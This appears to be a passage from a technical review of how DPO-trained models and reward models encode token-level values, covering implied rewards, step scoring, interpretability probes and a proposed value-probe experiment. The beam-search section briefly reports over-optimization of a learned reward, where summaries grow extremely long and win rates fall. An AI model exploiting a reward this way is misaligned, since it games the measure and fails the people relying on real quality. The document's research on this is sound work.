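Any language model $\pi$, even one with random weights, is the best policy if the reward for each finished answer is defined as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is optimal for some reward, though that reward need not be well behaved. The random network's running totals would also be perfect soft forecasts of its own final scores, so a test that compared the two would succeed whatever the network had learned.

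A DPO-trained model still differs from an ordinary reward model, which can assign any number to a prefix without changing its final scores. The DPO-trained model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so the final scores of all possible answers determine the running total at every prefix.

But preference data covers almost none of those answers. Each pair constrains only the difference between two totals, and any opening words that both answers share cancel out of the loss. The value of the shared opening therefore depends on the network's implicit scores for continuations no rater saw. Experiments are needed to test whether those scores match real preferences or real outcomes.

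### The ranking depends on β

With the reward at the end, $V^*$ is the same soft value that would make ARGS exact, taken over the reference model's continuations. For the earlier risky prefix, which leads to 6 or −6 with equal chance,

$$V^* = \beta\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{6/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-6/\beta}\right)$$

which falls from 5.31 at $\beta = 1$ to 1.70 at $\beta = 10$, while the safe prefix stays at 4. The order reverses at a $\beta$ just under 3. Two DPO runs that fitted the same rewards perfectly but used different values of $\beta$ could therefore rank these prefixes in opposite ways.

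Three of the studies below use $\beta$ of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.2, values low enough that the soft value is close to the best case. Suppose the risky prefix led to a reward of 6 only once in a thousand attempts and to −6 otherwise. Its average reward would be −5.99, but its soft value at $\beta = 0.05$ would be 5.65, still well above that of the safe prefix. With a small $\beta$, the values from a perfectly trained DPO model would therefore reflect what a policy could achieve if it were barely penalized for departing from the reference model, which may be very different from what the reference model would usually achieve.

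### The original evidence

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and looked at each token's log ratio. In their main example, the writer of a post asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 and the job was a management position. The log ratios were low at both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the training labels applied only to whole summaries.

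This is a promising sign of credit assignment, meaning that the network attributes the outcome to the tokens responsible. But it is an illustration, with no error rate measured over many summaries. A low score at a visible mistake could again be either a judgment of the text so far or a forecast of the outcome.

The search experiment rests on another consequence of the identity. Suppose a search looks several tokens ahead for the highest total of reward, reference log-probability and remaining value. Substituting the identity makes the values in the middle cancel, and the total becomes

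$$V^*(s) + \beta\sum_t\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The starting value is fixed, so the best continuation is the one to which the trained policy assigns the highest probability. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones, should then work like a search guided by a value function.

Beam search that kept five partial summaries instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15% on 256 test posts, where a win means that GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimization of a learned reward. The gain is weak evidence that the model encodes a value function, because beam search can also improve the output of language models without preference training. Running the same search on the reference model would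 show how much DPO contributed to the gain.

The theory also predicts something less welcome for anyone who wants to read the running total as a forecast. When the reference model picks the next token, the expected log ratio is

$$E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies are and is never negative. In the example, the average of +0.22 and −0.28 is −0.03. The total therefore tends to fall as the reference model writes, even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas ordinary values would stay level on average. Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less likely during training. In their runs with supervised fine-tuning first, the scores of preferred and rejected answers both declined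 while the gap between them grew.

### Scores for steps from labels for whole answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used the idea to score each step of a mathematics solution. They prove that any training loss works if the score of a whole answer is $\beta$ times its log ratio. The running total up to any token is then the soft average of the final scores over the reference model's possible continuations. The proof works backwards from the last token and uses only that probabilities add up to one, so it also applies to a badly trained network.

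They also prove that the soft value lies between the average final score, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the best possible score, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. They argue that step labels based on the average underestimate a step and labels based on the maximum overestimate it, so a value in between may be more accurate. However, the average is an underestimate only if a better policy will take over from the one that generated the continuations.

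For the experiments, they sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and labeled them by their final answers. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The trained network then picked one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem from MATH, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The figures below average over these three numbers of candidates and over three language models that wrote the solutions:

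| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution sampled | 39.1% |
| Probabilities from the original Llama model | 45.8% |
| ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model | 46.6% |
| Step scorer trained on sampled continuations | 47.8% |
| DPO-trained scorer | 50.4% |

The DPO scorer beat a scorer whose step labels came from sampling many continuations of each step, a way of estimating values that takes much more computation. Training the DPO scorer further on those step labels brought no gain. However, the original model's probabilities, before it was trained as a scorer, already gave about three fifths of the DPO scorer's advantage over a random pick, though Meta had given that model its own preference training. The task is also to choose among finished solutions, which doesn't require a forecast.

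A second result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the network had learned a good Q-function. When the DPO-trained network solved problems itself, it got 25.8% right, compared with 45.2% for the reference model it started from. By the identity, this policy is optimal for its own implied reward, so its answers must on average earn at least as much of that reward as the reference model's do. Unless something like formatting caused the 19-point fall in accuracy, the implied reward must not track correctness well on the answers the network itself writes. The network trained with another loss, KTO, was the weakest of Yuan and colleagues' scorers but the only one to solve more problems than the reference model, at 46.6%.

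Razin and colleagues show that a network can score answers accurately without being able to generate them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to prefer routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implied reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the network never generated a valid route. The implied reward depends on the log ratio of an answer's probabilities under the trained and reference models, so it can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, making that answer seven times as likely has almost no practical effect. This explains why better scoring need not improve the policy, but it doesn't explain why the policy would get worse.

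### Separating the scorer from the writer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, attribute the weakness of DPO's token scores to the network having to both write text and score it. In one GSM8K solution, they found that DPO gave high scores to line breaks but little weight to amounts that decided the answer, such as "\$7" and "\$133".

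Their alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), is a separate network that never writes. It outputs a logit $Z(s,a)$ for each token, and training compares the averages over two answers of lengths $N$ and $M$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right] - \gamma\right)$$

The offset $\gamma$ is a constant. Chen and colleagues start from the same soft-value equations as DPO, which contain a normalizing term at every token that makes the probabilities sum to one. They assume the optimal policy is almost deterministic, drop this term, and then show that the policy's logits equal its Q-values up to a constant for each prefix.

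Dropping the term removes the normalization that tied a prefix's score to the scores of its continuations, which the derivation does not make clear. The loss then depends only on an average over tokens, so the data no longer constrain $Z$ to be a Q-function, just as they don't constrain an ordinary reward model's prefix scores. If the token scores are useful, this must come from how the network generalizes across many answers.

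They do seem to be useful. Chen and colleagues trained scorers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The figures are average accuracies on GSM8K and MATH. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than PPO and, in this version, has no critic:

| Source of the reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model scoring whole answers | 46.7% | 48.6% |
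| DPO log ratios | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM | 52.6% | 53.3% |

The policy scored 45.3% before reinforcement learning, so DPO's token scores helped a little. They were better than whole-answer scores in one column and worse in the other. The PPO column is probably unfair to the whole-answer model, because the PPO set-up discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token, so a reward 50 tokens away kept only 0.5% of its weight. The REINFORCE comparison avoids this problem, and Q-RM still leads there by 4.7 points.

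Q-RM was nevertheless worse than both rivals at picking the better of two finished GSM8K solutions, so accuracy on whole answers does not reliably predict how well token scores will train a policy. On general instructions, with preference data from UltraFeedback, Q-RM had the best result under REINFORCE. Under PPO, Q-RM won 27.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, while an older method that also averages token scores, but does not interpret them as Q-values, won 28.9%. That difference is within the margin of error. Feedback on each token may explain much of the benefit, whether or not the scores are values.

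### Rewards from logits without any preferences

If every language model is optimal for some reward, one can ask what reward ordinary training on text implies. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, prove that the logits of a model trained to predict the next token solve a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They call the result the endogenous reward. For a whole answer it is

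$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so of two answers to the same prompt, the more probable one always has the higher reward. A popular misconception would outscore a correct answer that people rarely write. The interpretation assumes that the authors of the training text were close to optimal, which is more plausible for a curated set of good answers than for web pages.

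Li and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot recover the true reward, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. They instead show that the error in predicted preferences is at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the answer's length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. Because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative for a 500-token answer with $\alpha = 1$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, which is the difference between giving a token a 50% chance and a 50.2% chance. They report that, in practice, the endogenous reward outperforms prompting a language model to act as judge and can surpass reward models trained on preferences.

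The rewards for single tokens are less reliable than the total. Each includes the change in $V(s)$, a value that Li and colleagues compute from the sum of the exponentiated logits. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position does not change the model's predictions or training loss, but it shifts $V(s)$ by the same constant, so training does not determine the "expected future return" of a prefix. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning but avoids this problem by eliminating the value term and measuring each token's reward against a baseline. *LC-ERD* (2026) again presents a proof of the stronger claim that logits are soft Q-functions.

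### Implied rewards against ordinary reward models

The value of a prefix is a soft average of final scores, so it can only be as good as those scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two types were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the ordinary model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, and DPO's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

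The gap also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO model that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 and ran two more rounds of DPO on newly generated answers. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an ordinary reward model labeled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when DPO's implied reward labeled them.

Razin and colleagues found that how well implied rewards generalize, compared with ordinary reward models, depends on what changes between training and testing. They trained both types on a few fixed replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases. Ordinary reward models ranked every pair correctly. Implied rewards ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing, because training had shifted the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction. With real preference data, implied rewards were again weaker on paraphrased and translated answers, but did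 as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

Their explanation is based on how the network computes outputs from its hidden states. Suppose the preferred reply is the single token "Yes", the rejected one is "No", and the hidden states stay fixed. An ordinary reward head learns one set of weights for all texts, so if "Sure" produces a hidden state similar to that of "Yes", its score rises too. DPO changes only the vectors $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$, so the difference between the scores of "Sure" and "Nope" stays the same. Having a separate vector for each token makes Q-values linear in the hidden state, but it also means that a preference learned for one wording may not extend to another.

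## What probes of reward models have measured

A reward model's hidden states could contain a forecast that its head never outputs, like the running judgment in the toy network described earlier. Several teams have looked inside reward models, but almost always at the end of a finished answer, where there is nothing left to forecast. Their results still show where some of the information in a reward model comes from and how easily a probe can mislead.

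### Six qualities of a finished answer

Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test which qualities of an answer a reward model represents. Each of their single-layer probes uses a matrix $W_c$ to predict a label from the top-layer hidden state at the EOS token:

$$P(\text{label} \mid x,y) = \text{softmax}\big(h_{[x,y]}W_c\big)$$

The softmax function turns the matrix's outputs into probabilities. Each of six qualities has its own probe, trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled answers and tested on about 1,000 others. In the easier version, each quality has two classes, such as helpful and unhelpful.

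Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states. One of their main examples is GPM, a reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose probes average 79.6% accuracy against 75.2% for the original model. The separate qualities give a weaker impression, especially beside the results for another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B:

| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM |
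|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

RM-Gemma-2B's probes probably learned only to give every answer the same label. Probes of a reward model built on a different language model, OpenLLaMA 3B, have the same accuracy on four of the qualities and are within 0.2 points on the other two. On complexity, the probes of eleven of the reward models are exactly 90.9% accurate. Probes that always guessed the most common class would produce matches like these.

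If so, GPM clearly beats constant guessing only on harmlessness, where it also beats the original Llama model by 10.5 points, more than sampling error in 1,000 answers would explain. On the other five qualities, the Llama model's probes do worse than constant guessing. These probes might still pick up some information, because the training and test sets have different proportions of each class, which can lower a probe's accuracy even when it ranks answers well. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

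The comparison is also in some doubt because the main text describes the baselines as trained on preference data, while a table caption describes them as untrained. The listed names are those of ordinary chat and base models, which fits the caption.

Two further experiments suggest that the final hidden states contain useful information. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each in PPO. For each of the six qualities, probe accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8, though more training data could have improved both. They also skipped PPO updates for answers whose final hidden states were far from the typical hidden states for all six qualities. This raised the win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas skipping the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%.

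MRMBench compared four layers in each of two reward models and found that the top layer worked best. It did not compare token positions, so its results cannot show whether the same information is available earlier in an answer, let alone whether the hidden states predict the answer's outcome.

### A reward built from sparse features

A probe looks for a quality that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of features, by rewriting each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into a reward model called SARM. The autoencoder computes

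$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state from the middle layer, $b$ is a learned offset, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero. With Llama 3 8B's hidden states of 4,096 entries, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

Zhang and colleagues first train the autoencoder on general web text, without preferences. They then freeze its encoder, discard the layers above it and train the layers below, together with a linear head, on about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of the features at the answer's last token:

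$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The score is a weighted sum of features, so each feature's contribution is visible. GPT-4o read texts that activated particular features and described what they had in common. A feature for ethical considerations had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. This shows that the feature is selective, but it is weaker evidence about how the network reaches its judgments, because changing the weight of an active feature always changes the sum.

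SARM scored 73.6 overall on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, but only 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer of the same size replaced its pretrained encoder. Features learned before preference training thus seem to help a reward model score answers. But SARM reads them only at the last token, and descriptions such as "ethical considerations" refer to the text already written. One of the thousands of other features might forecast the outcome. Testing for this would require running the encoder on prefixes and comparing each feature with the rewards of sampled continuations.

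### Where in the network the score forms

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, released a toolkit in April 2026 for examining how a reward model computes its score. Its main tool applies the reward head's weights $w$ to the hidden state at each layer $\ell$, not just the last, and compares the two answers in a preference pair:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = w\cdot\big(h^{(\ell)}_{[x,y_w]} - h^{(\ell)}_{[x,y_l]}\big)$$

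The toolkit then measures the depth, as a fraction of the network, at which this difference first reaches half its final size. Nadaf tested two 32-layer reward models on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model, the average depth was 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the kind of pair, so the difference reached half its final size only in about the last tenth of the network. In ArmoRM, the average depth was 0.64 to 0.78, with much more variation between pairs.

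Earlier layers could represent the judgment in a direction that $w$ doesn't read, as the toy network did at earlier tokens, so a late result does not mean that the judgment is missing from them. SARM makes this plausible. It computes its score from the middle of a Llama model, yet it slightly outperforms the Skywork model's 71.8 on RewardBench 2. The comparison is imperfect because SARM's training also changed the layers below the autoencoder.

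The ArmoRM figures need more caution because the toolkit averages the directions of the model's 19 heads, while ArmoRM itself combines their scores with weights that depend on the prompt. A head's label, such as helpfulness or safety, also doesn't establish what its score means, so it needs checking on the data at hand. For example, a helpfulness head may fail to pick the preferred answer when people chose it for other reasons.

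Nadaf also compared two ways of measuring how much each part of a network matters. Attribution measures how much a part adds to the final score along $w$. Patching replaces a part's activations with those from the other answer in the pair and measures how much the score changes. On one helpfulness pair, the parts that added most to Skywork's score were in the last three layers, but patching them barely changed the score. Patching a part of the first layer changed it by 30.31.

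The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.445 across the 64 parts for that pair. The average over three pairs was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so attribution did not reveal which parts the score depended on. However, three pairs is a very small sample, and the patch may have put the network in a state that no real text would produce, because the change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average score gap for helpfulness pairs.

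The toolkit includes an intervention like the one needed to test whether a network uses a value. It adds a direction representing some concept to the hidden state and records the change in the score. For Skywork, the change was almost exactly proportional to how closely the direction matched $w$:

| Concept | Similarity to $w$ (cosine) | Change in score per unit added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.9 |
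| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.9 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.9 |

The near-constant ratio suggests that the added vectors mostly reached the head without much further computation. If so, the intervention adds little to what the similarity to $w$ already showed. Testing for a value would still require an intervention midway through the answer.

All of the reported layer measurements use the final token, so they show how a score develops across layers but not across words. Nadaf lists the analysis of separate reasoning steps as future work.

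### Why one-word scores are not Q-values

Another way to study a reward model is to have it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the same prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced this method, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues summarize and extend its results in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The earlier study gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

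A list with one score for every possible token looks like a list of Q-values, but each score is the reward for an answer that consists of that token alone. A Q-value for the first token would average the rewards of the complete answers that begin with it. Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

| First word | Score as a one-word answer | What the policy does next | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
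| "Love" | 3 | Stops half the time, otherwise rambles and earns −1 | 1 |
| "The" | −4 | Always continues to a good sentence that earns 2.5 | 2.5 |

"Love" is the better one-word answer, but "The" is a better first word for this policy. In PPO terms, the one-word score is the Q-value of ending the answer after that word. It would equal the Q-value of the word itself only if the policy always stopped there. The method can therefore show what a reward model scores highly in a finished answer, but not how an unfinished answer is likely to turn out.

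### What survives from the base model

The "values" in Christian and colleagues' title are human values, such as freedom and friendship, not expected returns. Their study is relevant because it tests how much of the original language model remains in a reward model after preference training.

One study used established word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which includes success and ability, and communion, which includes love and family. On positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. On negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, even before instruction training.

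Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings to rule out differences in preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. With roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset, most of the gap disappeared. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

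Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, may have helped the original preferences persist in the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained. They also found a large gap in reward models from Yang and colleagues, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models were trained with a text loss meant to preserve the language model's features. The text loss may be responsible for the gap, though Christian and colleagues note that this needs a targeted experiment.

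These experiments measured scores, not hidden states, but a lasting difference in scores implies that the networks retain something from the language models they came from. They could also retain any forecast that the language model learned before preference training. Finding a forecast in a reward model would therefore not show that the model learned it from preferences.

### The missing experiment

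As of October 2026, no published study appears to have taken an ordinary reward model's hidden states partway through answers and trained a probe to predict sampled returns from them. The value head in *The Flip Side of RLHF* comes close because its inputs are frozen hidden states, but it is trained only on prompts. Nath and colleagues measured similarity to a goal partway through answers, but only in a model trained with their contrastive loss.

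With $K$ sampled continuations of each prefix $s$, the target and a linear probe's prediction of it would be:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k), \qquad \hat V(s) \approx a\cdot h(s) + c$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the probe's learned weights and offset. The usual measure of success is $R^2$, the share of variation in the targets that the probe predicts on new prompts.

The number of continuations per prefix limits how high $R^2$ can go. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of prefixes like A and B from the earlier example, which end well 70% and 20% of the time. With one continuation per prefix, a probe that predicted these probabilities exactly would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.25, because the rest of the variation is luck. With 16 continuations, it could reach 0.84. A low $R^2$ on single outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

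### Controls for a value probe

The baseline probe on the original language model should use the same prefixes, layers and targets as the probe on the reward model. Comparing the reward model probe with the reward head's scores on those prefixes would show whether the hidden states contain information that the head's scores don't reflect.

Prompt difficulty can inflate $R^2$ as well as AUROC. Suppose half the prompts have an average value of 0.8 and half 0.2, and each prompt's prefixes lie 0.1 above or below its average. A probe that predicted only each prompt's average would reach an $R^2$ of 0.90. Subtracting each prompt's average from the targets and predictions removes this advantage. Keeping all of a prompt's prefixes in either the training set or the test set also prevents the probe from benefiting from memorized prompts.

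Length can mislead in a similar way. Only long answers have a 400th token, so if long answers fail more often, a probe could predict lower values at that position by detecting the position alone. Comparing prefixes with the same number of tokens solves this, but cutting every answer in half doesn't, because the prefix's length then depends on the original answer's length. This matters most when the probe is predicting the original answer's reward rather than the average reward over new continuations.

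Shuffling the training targets provides a further check. If the experimenter shuffles them among prefixes of the same prompt, each prompt keeps its average target, but the link between each prefix and its outcome disappears. Any remaining accuracy on the true test targets must come from the prompt or from something else unrelated to how promising the prefix is. If the experimenter shuffles the targets across all prompts, the probe should predict no better than chance. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the test set.

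Sampling continuations from two specified policies would be more informative than using one. If a weak and a strong language model have different chances of success from the same prefixes, the experimenter can check which model's returns the reward model's hidden states predict better. The experimenter could also check whether the hidden states better predict the reward model's own final scores or correctness.

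None of these controls separates a forecast from a judgment of the text so far, but prefixes from Yu and colleagues' Game of 24 could. Some legal moves make the puzzle impossible to solve. If a probe on the reward model gave such a move a low value, and the same probe on the original language model did not, that would be good evidence that the network learned to look ahead during reward training.
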